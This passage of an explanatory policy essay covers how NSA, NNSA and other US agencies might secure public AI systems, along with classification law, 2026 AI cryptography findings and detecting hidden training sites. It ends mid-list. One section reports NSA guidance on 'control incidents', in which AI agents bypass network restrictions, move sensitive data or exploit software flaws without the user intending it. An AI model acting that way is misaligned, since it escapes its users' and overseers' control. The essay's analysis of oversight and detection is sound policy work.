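# The role of intelligence and classified-information agencies in securing public-facing AI systems

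## The agencies and what a public AI system has to be protected from

The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which commercial AI models the government should look at early. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secrets and systems. President Trump gave its director this job in June 2026 through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, officials measure a model's hacking ability with a classified test, and the director determines whether the result makes it a "covered frontier model". A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers take part voluntarily.

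Most of these models are, or soon become, public products that anyone can reach through an app or a programming interface. Their safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that keep a deployed model from giving dangerous help. The model and its safeguards together make up a public-facing AI system.

Governments usually leave the safety of public products to civilian regulators, who publish their standards. Merve Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, compares the new arrangement unfavorably with drug approval. A participating company will presumably learn how its own model scored, but outside researchers and journalists cannot find out where the threshold lies, how officials set it, or whether they apply it consistently. She acknowledges that the test is secret because publishing it would show adversaries which attacks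 the government can and cannot detect. Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, is just as critical of the secrecy but accepts the premise that models with advanced hacking skills have both civilian and military uses. Governments have reviewed technologies of that kind before release for decades.

NSA also wants to use these models itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency was seeking "access to all the models", partly to get better AI for its own use faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. Axios had reported in April that NSA was already using a model that Anthropic, its developer, had restricted to about 40 organizations because of its offensive hacking capabilities, as The Decoder relayed in *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. NSA is therefore both an examiner and a user of these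 models, and it has its own interest in the hacking capabilities it examines.

None of this settles whether the arrangement is bad. Professional hackers and nuclear weapons designers know things about their fields that a civilian regulator does not. The question is what agencies built around secrecy can add to the security of a product that anyone can open in a browser, and what gets in their way.

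### Who the agencies are

NSA belongs to the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. Its director answers to both the secretary of that department and the Director of National Intelligence. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* groups the agency's work under cryptology, which has an attacking and a defending side. The agency collects signals intelligence (information from intercepted foreign communications), and it makes the codes and defenses that keep American military communications and weapons systems secure. Both sides have limits that exclude a chatbot on a student's phone. NSA may gather information only about international terrorists and foreign powers, organizations or persons. On defense, it protects "national security systems", roughly the government's military and intelligence networks, with a focus on the defense industrial base, meaning the companies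 that supply the military.

In September 2023, General Paul Nakasone, then the director of NSA, announced an AI security center. *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, traced the decision to an NSA study that had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. Nakasone wanted the center to apply foreign intelligence to AI security and to develop best practices and evaluation methods, and he singled out AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. A year later, in the Department of War's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, his successor, General Timothy Haugh, spoke somewhat more broadly of protecting intellectual property and defending models "to ensure that they're being used properly". That could be read to include the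 public's use of a commercial model, though neither general dwelt on it.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The Hindustan Times printed the order in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For now, the new terms cover exactly the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, so the renamed bodies, including NSA's center (now the Super Intelligence Security Center), kept their duties.

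The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, looks after the country's nuclear warheads. It also works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction abroad and responds to nuclear and radiological emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, the Defense Department develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that deliver the warheads, while the Energy Department and NNSA oversee the design and production of the warheads themselves. Much of the expertise is at three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their staff can judge whether a chatbot's answer about a nuclear bomb is right, which hardly anyone outside the laboratories can do.

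The Director of National Intelligence oversees NSA and the other intelligence agencies and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. *What We Do*, from the director's office (ODNI), describes the group the director heads as a coalition of 18 agencies and organizations. The current director is Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In October 2026 Trump also made him head of a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force assigned to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups and to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Eastern Eye reported that the task force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff.

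Two civilian bodies also matter. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the government's civilian networks and can issue binding directives to other federal agencies. It also helps outside organizations that run important systems but have little money for security. The White House gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

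The other is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" but assigned the center national security work: voluntary agreements with AI developers, and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The center has since been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's page on it lists the same tasks almost word for word. Nuclear weapons are not among the examples, which makes sense because the center leads unclassified evaluations and the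 facts needed to check an answer about nuclear weapons are mostly secret.

### What makes information classified

Classified information is information that the government restricts to certain people because its release would harm national security. Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have set most of the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. These orders set who may classify information, which labels they may use, who may read it and when it is declassified.

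Classified information has three levels, based on the damage expected from a leak. The release of Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". Dave Roos, who explains that last phrase in a history of the system for History.com, writes that the government produces 90 million classified documents a year, only a small portion of them Top Secret.

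To read classified material, a person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and hold a clearance, which is an official finding that the person can be trusted with material up to a given level. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that their job requires that particular document. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for satellite work therefore has no right to see the classified results of a hacking test on an AI model. An engineer at the company that built the model may have no clearance, in which case she cannot see classified results about her own work.

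Nuclear weapons information follows different rules and belongs to a legal category called Restricted Data. The legal definition, reproduced in the Energy Department's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce nuclear energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or formally moved to another category.

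Restricted Data differs from ordinary classified information in two ways, the first of which is who makes the rules. A statute, the Atomic Energy Act, defines Restricted Data, whereas an executive order governs nearly everything else that officials classify, as the Department of Energy's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010) explains to government staff. A president can therefore rewrite the general system alone but needs Congress to redefine Restricted Data.

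The second difference is that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it, whereas other information becomes classified only when an authorized official decides that it should be. A chatbot that worked out a correct detail of warhead design from public physics would therefore have produced information in a secret category without any document leaking. The company's own staff would probably lack both the knowledge to notice and the clearance to be told.

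### Four jobs that go by one name

The NSA's page *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines its subject as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing" and from attacks, theft and damage. Securing an AI model can mean at least four different jobs, and the agencies are not equally prepared for them.

Theft is the most familiar threat. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. The thief also escapes most of the safeguards, because filters and account monitoring run on the developer's machines, and further training can wear away any refusals trained into the weights. NSA's defensive side already works to keep foreign spies out of valuable computers, so protecting weights fits closely with its existing work. In June 2026 Trump directed the national security agencies to guard frontier models and the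 data centers that power them from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. CAISI also has a role, since NIST (2026) listed protecting US AI from adversaries among the center's focus areas that March. However, NSA is used to protecting the government and its suppliers, while an AI developer's data center is private property and the company controls access to it.

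Misuse by customers is a different problem because the adversary has a legitimate account, like millions of others, and uses it to ask for help with a weapon or a break-in. The system has to recognize the dangerous request and refuse it, ideally without also refusing a chemistry student who asks something similar. The agencies know what a dangerous answer looks like. NSA can judge hacking help and NNSA can judge nuclear help, and both can join in red-teaming, which is testing a system by trying to make it do what it should not. The hacking test for covered frontier models mainly addresses misuse, since it measures how much harm a model could help someone do and not how well the company guards its weights. The company has to run the safeguards day to day, because that means reading or filtering the conversations of ordinary people, many of them Americans, and an agency whose intelligence authorities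 are directed at foreign targets is badly placed to do it.

An AI agent can cause a security incident even when nobody is attacking. AI developers now sell these agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a command line. On October 20, 2026, NSA's center, CAISSI, CISA and others published guidance on "control incidents", in which agents take significant real-world actions that the user did not intend. In the examples in NSA (2026), an agent gets around network restrictions, moves sensitive data somewhere it should not be, or exploits a software flaw to gain access. The guidance offers ten practices for preparing for such incidents, with an emphasis on the testing stage.

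Those examples look like an ordinary intrusion to a network defender, and many of the same skills apply. Defenders already know how to limit what a program can reach, spot an odd connection, cut it off and work out what happened. They can end an ordinary intrusion by removing the intruder, but here the unwanted behavior comes from the model the company meant to run, and getting rid of it may mean training the model differently. Nothing in the agencies' stated missions suggests particular skill at that, and AI developers themselves are still learning how to do it.

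The last job is to prevent dangerous models from being built. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Once the weights are public, there is nothing left to steal, the developer can no longer monitor users who run the model on their own machines, and the release cannot be undone. If such a model is too dangerous, it has to be stopped before release, and perhaps before training. Yet the White House told developers in August 2026 that it would exclude open-weight models from the new testing program, ExecutiveGov reported. The June order also bars reading its testing section as authorizing a mandatory license for new models.

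The agencies have experience with something like prevention from their work on nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies watch foreign weapons programs, and NNSA works against the spread of nuclear weapons. But that work relies partly on the fact that a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. An AI project needs chips, electricity and people, all of which are also needed for harmless work. Finding a dangerous project also doesn't give an agency the power to stop it, especially if the project belongs to an American company that is breaking no law. The closest US law comes to banning dangerous knowledge is the Restricted Data category, which Congress created for atomic energy.

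## Whether secrecy laws could stop dangerous AI research

The ordinary classification system does not apply to most AI research. The 2009 executive order behind it lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. If an AI company discovers a dangerous technique using its own money and computers, the technique meets none of these conditions. The company may brief the government, and officials may classify their notes, but the company normally remains free to publish its own work. To prevent publication, the government needs a contract, the company's agreement or a statute. Two federal statutes can make a private person's discovery secret.

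### Two laws that apply to private discoveries

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The Act treats Restricted Data as secret from the start, with no exception for data that a private person works out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret", though the phrase is not in the statute.

The Energy Department can declassify such information only if it finds that publication would pose no undue risk to the country's defense. Until then, a person who passes it on intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. A person who only has reason to believe it will have that effect faces up to ten years. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction to prevent a disclosure, which is what a government worried about a forthcoming paper would want.

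The government has rarely used the Atomic Energy Act against people outside the weapons program. In 2001 the Energy Department did apply it to parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that Silex, a private Australian company, had developed.

The Act's secrecy rules, which cover Restricted Data, only control who learns how to build an atomic weapon. Separate provisions forbid private persons to make or possess one, and require a license to hold plutonium or enriched uranium.

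Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent office staff screen applications and show sensitive ones to the defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the head of the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent claim and risks two years in prison. A little over 6,000 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to patent office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. Many cover inventions that the government paid for.

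The second law leaves a gap for AI research because only inventors who apply for patents can receive an order. AI developers can instead keep a training method as a trade secret, and mathematicians cannot patent theorems.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government tested the born-secret rule in court once, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot, had used encyclopedias, interviews and visits to weapons plants to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works, without access to classified documents. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his account as an argument against nuclear secrecy, and its editors asked the Energy Department to check a draft. The department replied that the draft contained Restricted Data. When the magazine refused to remove it, the government sued.

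In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction against publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article wasn't enough to build a bomb, which also requires an industrial base, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers were historical and because Congress had authorized an injunction by statute in this case.

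The injunction held for about six months. During that time, other people looked for the same information. One researcher found reports on thermonuclear weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described his own version of the design in a long letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed it on September 16. The government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue, and nobody went to prison. Because the appeals court never ruled, it is still unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to apply the born-secret rule to a private citizen's own work.

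The government did persuade one judge to block publication of an article about hydrogen bombs, but the injunction bound only one magazine, and the information was available to anyone willing to look. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland was broadly right, which a foreign weapons designer could not have known from the article alone. The weapons laboratories already had reason to expect that outsiders could work out a design. In the 1960s Lawrence Livermore had asked a few young physicists without access to weapons secrets to design a fission bomb, and in about three years they produced a credible design.

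Still, nobody has built a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article. The hard part was always getting the material and building the factories, and the government's controls on both stayed in place after the article was published.

### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

Cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, is a closer parallel to AI because the dangerous thing is an idea that anyone with a computer can use. Until the 1970s, the NSA and its foreign counterparts did almost all the research in the field. Then professors at Stanford and MIT began publishing work on public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages.

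In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society behind an upcoming conference and warned that speakers might break arms export rules. The NSA denied asking him to write. Martin Hellman of Stanford took legal advice and presented his students' papers himself. At MIT the inventors of RSA, which became one of the main systems protecting the internet, held back copies of their paper for some months before mailing them.

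The following year the government turned to the Invention Secrecy Act. It issued one secrecy order to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, for a cipher device, and another to a group of inventors in Seattle who had built a voice scrambler. Both made their cases public, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA director, argued for some legal power over cryptographic research, but Congress did not grant it. He got a study group of academics and officials instead, which recommended voluntary review in 1981. Authors could send papers to NSA before publication and refuse any changes it requested. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented even from voluntary review. Researchers went on publishing, and by the late 1990s strong encryption was built into ordinary web browsers.

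Secrecy can delay the spread of a discovery, sometimes by many years. Mathematicians at GCHQ, NSA's British counterpart, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but the Stanford and MIT researchers rediscovered it within a few years. Another secret lasted much longer. In 1974, IBM engineers designing a government encryption standard discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, after discussions with NSA, kept the method secret. Academics published it about 15 years later. The difference probably has a lot to do with how many capable people were working on each problem, and AI models that do mathematics add to the capacity for such work.

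### Whether a chatbot's answer can be Restricted Data

If a chatbot worked out a secret warhead detail from public physics, its answer would fit the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data as written, because the Act defines the term by subject matter, regardless of who or what produced the information. No court has ruled on this point, and a company could raise the same constitutional objections that *The Progressive* did.

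The company's liability depends on what it knows. The main criminal provisions require intent, or at least reason to believe that the disclosure will do harm. A company whose staff cannot tell whether the model's answer is right hardly meets that standard. But if an official with the right clearance confirms the answer and the company leaves the model unchanged, it can no longer plead ignorance. This gives companies an awkward incentive not to ask, which is one reason NNSA's chatbot tests depend on goodwill from both sides.

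The stored conversation would also be a problem, because it would be a document containing Restricted Data on a commercial server, open to staff without clearances, with a second copy on the user's screen. It is harder to say whether the law covers the model weights. The criminal provisions cover documents and other items "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, and the government could argue that a model which reliably produces the detail incorporates it. On that reading, the company would have to guard the weights as strictly as a warhead blueprint. An open-weight model would be a far worse problem, since thousands of people might already have downloaded it. The reading is drastic, and I doubt any administration would want to defend it in court when it could quietly ask for a filter.

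Chatbots make things up, and a weapons design detail they invent may not be secret. But an official who publicly called it wrong would help the next person get it right, so staff with security clearances generally refuse to comment publicly on weapons information, whether or not it is accurate.

### Why bombs were easier to control

People who want tight control of AI often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. How well it fits depends on which part of the nuclear system they mean.

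| | Scarce physical input? | Few holders? | Recognizable in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | No, though a design is useless without the material | Few for details, many for basic principles | Largely: experts know which facts matter |
| Fissile material | Yes: plutonium or enriched uranium | Yes: governments and licensed operators | Yes: instruments can identify it |
| Code-breaking methods | No, though some attacks need a lot of computing | Few until someone publishes | Partly: a working attack is obvious, the research leading to it is not |
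| Frontier AI training | Yes: advanced chips and power, which also serve harmless work | Few at the frontier, more as costs fall | Poorly: developers find many abilities by testing the trained model |

Nuclear control relied mostly on restricting fissile material. Bomb designs are harder to control, as the *Progressive* case showed. The chips and power used to train frontier AI resemble fissile material, so some people look to them as signs of training. But secrecy law restricts information, and the information behind a frontier model is mostly general computer science that students learn and companies use for ordinary products.

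A secrecy law has to describe the research it restricts. When Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act, "the design of atomic weapons" was a workable description. No description works as well for research that will make an AI model dangerous. A method that makes a model better at mathematics may also make it better at breaking codes, and its inventors may not know this until they test the model.

Code-breaking is unusual because a successful attack can be easy to recognize. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A claim that an attack is merely faster than before is much harder to check, and even a computer-verified proof helps only if the theorem states the claim correctly.

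### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

AI companies began producing results of both kinds in the summer of 2026. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. One of its researchers had developed the attack with the company's Mythos Preview model, and it ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. A second result, on the widely used cipher AES, was a subtler speedup that did not fully break the cipher. Anthropic voluntarily gave the US government advance copies of its findings, told HAWK's designers in June, and timed its release to coincide with a notice on a public NIST mailing list.

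By October the worry had spread. After OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the world's leading cryptographers feared what further progress could do to their field.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace today's encryption before quantum computers can break it. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics underlying two of these standards. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of independent cryptographers, the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

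Two days later NSA disclosed that frontier AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to the statement in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. NSA called the threat significant and told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It did not name the companies or the algorithms.

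What was discovered is still secret. The available clues come from people with different amounts of knowledge and different reasons to talk:

- Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ), told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's published papers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that he declined to name the algorithms or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers.
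- The Financial Times traced the warning to unpublished results from both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, relayed. Two of the newspaper's sources said that RSA-2048, the common version of RSA, was not broken.
- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and could not yet share all the details. When someone asked what was affected, he advised people to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of public-key systems, according to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*.
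- Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, suspected common elliptic-curve systems with 256-bit keys. Cornelißen notes that the later reports neither confirm nor refute this, though it would fit with RSA-2048 being safe.

Prince's advice is consistent with the Financial Times's sources. A quantum computer would threaten both families, so a cautious engineer replaces both, whichever one the discovery concerns.

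Whitehouse's confirmation is the best public evidence that the discovery is real, because he spoke on the record for a second government. However, his agency learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so his confirmation is not fully independent.

On December 2, the same day as NSA's warning, NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director gave the official assessment of the danger in a joint statement. They found no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. On December 3 the administration's AI task force met OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies that had signed its AI accord, and the White House announced that they had "reiterated the government's assessment" (CNA, 2026).

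Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the calm joint statement and NSA's alarm addressed different questions, and he seems to be right, although ITPro and some readers treated them as a disagreement between agencies. A weakness that takes years to exploit doesn't immediately threaten a bank transfer, but it matters a great deal for a diplomatic cable that has to stay secret until 2045, because foreign spies already record encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. The joint statement is also consistent with a threat that is immediate but narrow.

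A harder problem is that the companies that made the discoveries helped to judge how bad they were. The agencies wrote that they had reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". Outside cryptographers examined Anthropic's published papers within days and could explain why they were not alarming, but they have not had the chance to examine the secret results.

### A request instead of an order

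The government seems to have restricted the research, though the reports mention no secrecy order or injunction. The New York Times reported that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request came weeks before the public warning. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and neither NSA nor the companies have confirmed or denied the story. When journalists asked why the details had not come out, Whitehouse referred them to NSA, which suggests the decision to withhold them was at least partly NSA's.

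OpenAI had also restricted its own research. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that the work continues, but only on a need-to-know basis, a rule borrowed from classified work. It is unclear whether Chen acted on NSA's request. According to Cornelißen's summary of the New York Times report, OpenAI sealed off the work before NSA asked.

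If the reports are accurate, NSA got more from two companies by asking than it got from the universities in 1981. The voluntary review then covered publication, while this request covered the research itself. It probably helped that NSA had only two companies to ask, that both want good relations with the government, and that their own staff were frightened of the results.

The weak point is that other researchers can continue the work. OpenAI has released models that outside researchers can download and run on their own computers, The Free Press Journal notes, and a researcher who uses one to find a flaw can publish it. A foreign laboratory has no reason to honor a request from NSA. NSA has also reportedly spent months using AI to examine cryptographic standards and kept the results secret, so the pause did not stop the research everywhere and moved some of it closer to an agency that also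 breaks codes.

### The best cases for and against classification

The best case for classifying some AI research is narrow. Suppose a company finds a way to break a widely used encryption system. Few people know the method, anyone could copy it from a single paper, and a replacement for the system exists but takes years to install. Keeping the method secret for those years protects people who can't protect themselves. According to Cornelißen, Cloudflare has moved its deadline for switching fully to post-quantum systems from 2029 to the end of 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Every month of secrecy before then has some value, and a secret of this kind can last long enough to be useful, as differential cryptanalysis did.

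A statute would also arguably be better than an informal request from NSA, because it could bind a company that refused to cooperate. It could also set an end date, give the company a right of appeal and compensate it for its losses, as the Invention Secrecy Act does for inventors. An informal request has none of these protections, and the public learns of it only if somebody tells a newspaper.

One argument against using secrecy laws to stop dangerous AI research is that it is hard to define what they should cover. A rule covering "data concerning the design of frontier AI models" would also cover university courses and much of the software industry, and many of the people doing the work are foreign citizens who could not get clearances. A rule limited to dangerous results would avoid that, but it would apply only after somebody had done the dangerous research.

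Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can catch mistakes. *some notes about anthropics new results* warns that AI models are good at producing results that look real but are misleading, so human checking matters more than it used to. Secrecy also makes decisions harder for system owners, who have to choose which equipment to replace first when NSA has told them that something is weak but not what. This may be tolerable for national security systems, since NSA can brief people with clearances, but a hospital has to guess or replace everything.

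The strongest objection is that secrecy laws were never designed to stop research. The United States kept designing hydrogen bombs in secret at Los Alamos and Livermore, and codebreaking also continued in secret. Classifying a line of AI research would restrict who may know about it, and a few companies and agencies would probably continue the work with fewer outsiders watching. Accepting less outside scrutiny is reasonable for a specific flaw in encryption, because secrecy gains time for repairs. Secrecy would help much less with a model that is dangerous to build at all, because the danger comes from the people who are allowed to know about it. Stopping them would take something closer to the licensing and material controls in the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI.

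## Detecting dangerous AI development through intelligence collection

Licenses and material controls only work on projects that the government knows about. American companies announce their largest data centers, but a foreign military might hide its own. Intelligence services have spent decades looking for other countries' hidden weapons programs, and researchers have begun to study how much of that experience applies to AI. Most of these researchers assume a treaty that limits large training runs and ask whether anyone could catch a country that cheated. Without a treaty, a government has to find the same sites without inspectors' help.

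*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods of checking compliance by how much access the suspected country has to grant. Intelligence services can use one group, national technical means, with little or no access. In arms control, the term covers satellite images, intercepted signals and other remote sensing. Spies and informants don't need the country's permission either.

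### Signs of a large project

Chip purchases can reveal a project before it has a working building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and that three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. With so few suppliers, sales and shipping records can lead investigators to a buyer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that financial intelligence could also detect chip rentals and hiring.

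Many chips still go untracked. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Satellites are most useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found that the official timelines were unreliable. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded that heat sensors would probably miss a working data center on the seabed, except in shallow, calm water, but that satellites and ship tracking had a much better chance of detecting its construction. They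 think a state cheating on a treaty would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

Once running, the site draws power and gives off heat day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. An analyst with access to electricity records can look for that steady demand, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories have it too. A project could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for a very large cluster of chips.

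Analysts can tell from a data center's power use and heat that it is busy, but not what it is being used for. The same building could be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it.

A meter on the site's power supply might distinguish training from answering customers' queries. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls rhythmically. Answering queries produces no steady rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for this pattern and tested it on simulated data. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes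 of readings. It also caught at least 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. They have not tested it at a real data center, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. Someone would also have to install the meter, which an inspector could reasonably request but a spy would find difficult to do.

Intercepted communications and human sources can help at any stage. An intercepted message might reveal a plan before anyone orders a chip, or test results after training ends. Large projects also involve many people who might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. A secret project would use a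 smaller, more carefully vetted team, and that team can shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### A worked example

These figures are arithmetic and do not describe a real project. Suppose a country trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 200,000 H100s. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the project gets 40% of that in practice:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

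Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts (MW), including servers and networking, so this project would draw about 300 MW. That is roughly the average power use of 250,000 American homes, and it would be hard to hide.

If better methods cut the computation needed for the same capability to a third each year, the project can build a smaller site, or it can keep the original site and finish sooner.

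| Years later | Operations needed | Chips for a 72-day run | Power for that run | Time on all 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 300 MW | 72 days |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 67,000 | 100 MW | 24 days |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 22,000 | 33 MW | 8 days |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 7,400 | 11 MW | under 3 days |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2,500 | 4 MW | about 21 hours |

The one-third rate is an assumption, and a slower rate would keep the site visible for longer. Newer chips would shorten that time because they do more work per watt.

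The table tracks one fixed level of capability. Developers at the frontier tend to spend their savings on stronger models, so the newest projects may stay large and easy to see. Intelligence services would then see frontier projects well but gradually lose sight of projects that match what the frontier could do three years earlier. This gap is serious if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as the level at which they can first help an amateur build a weapon.

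### How soon someone would find a hidden data center

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find only sites of about 10 MW or more, which is about 10,000 H100s by their slightly lower figure for power per chip. The worked example reaches that size in about three years.

The estimated detection limit depends mostly on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling unit found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with nothing distinctive outside. The paper cites an image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. The paper cautions that its limit relies on this one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may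 be able to find smaller sites.

They are less confident about sites that someone is trying to hide. They cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal. Production records roughly limit how many chips could be hidden, because researchers can trace most of the world's AI chips to an owner. About a million may remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for five projects the size of the worked example, but it is unlikely that one buyer has them all.

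These are estimates of size, and the verification studies do not estimate how many months a site would stay hidden. The one-day figure from Kimpson and colleagues applies to a site that already has a meter. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of national intelligence "unclear", and anyone publicly estimating search time would have to guess what intelligence agencies can do.

Nuclear programs offer a rough comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four clear covert efforts that the international community has uncovered since 1991:

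- Iraq's uranium enrichment, which dated from before 1991
- Iran's undeclared enrichment and heavy water facilities, revealed in 2002
- a Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007
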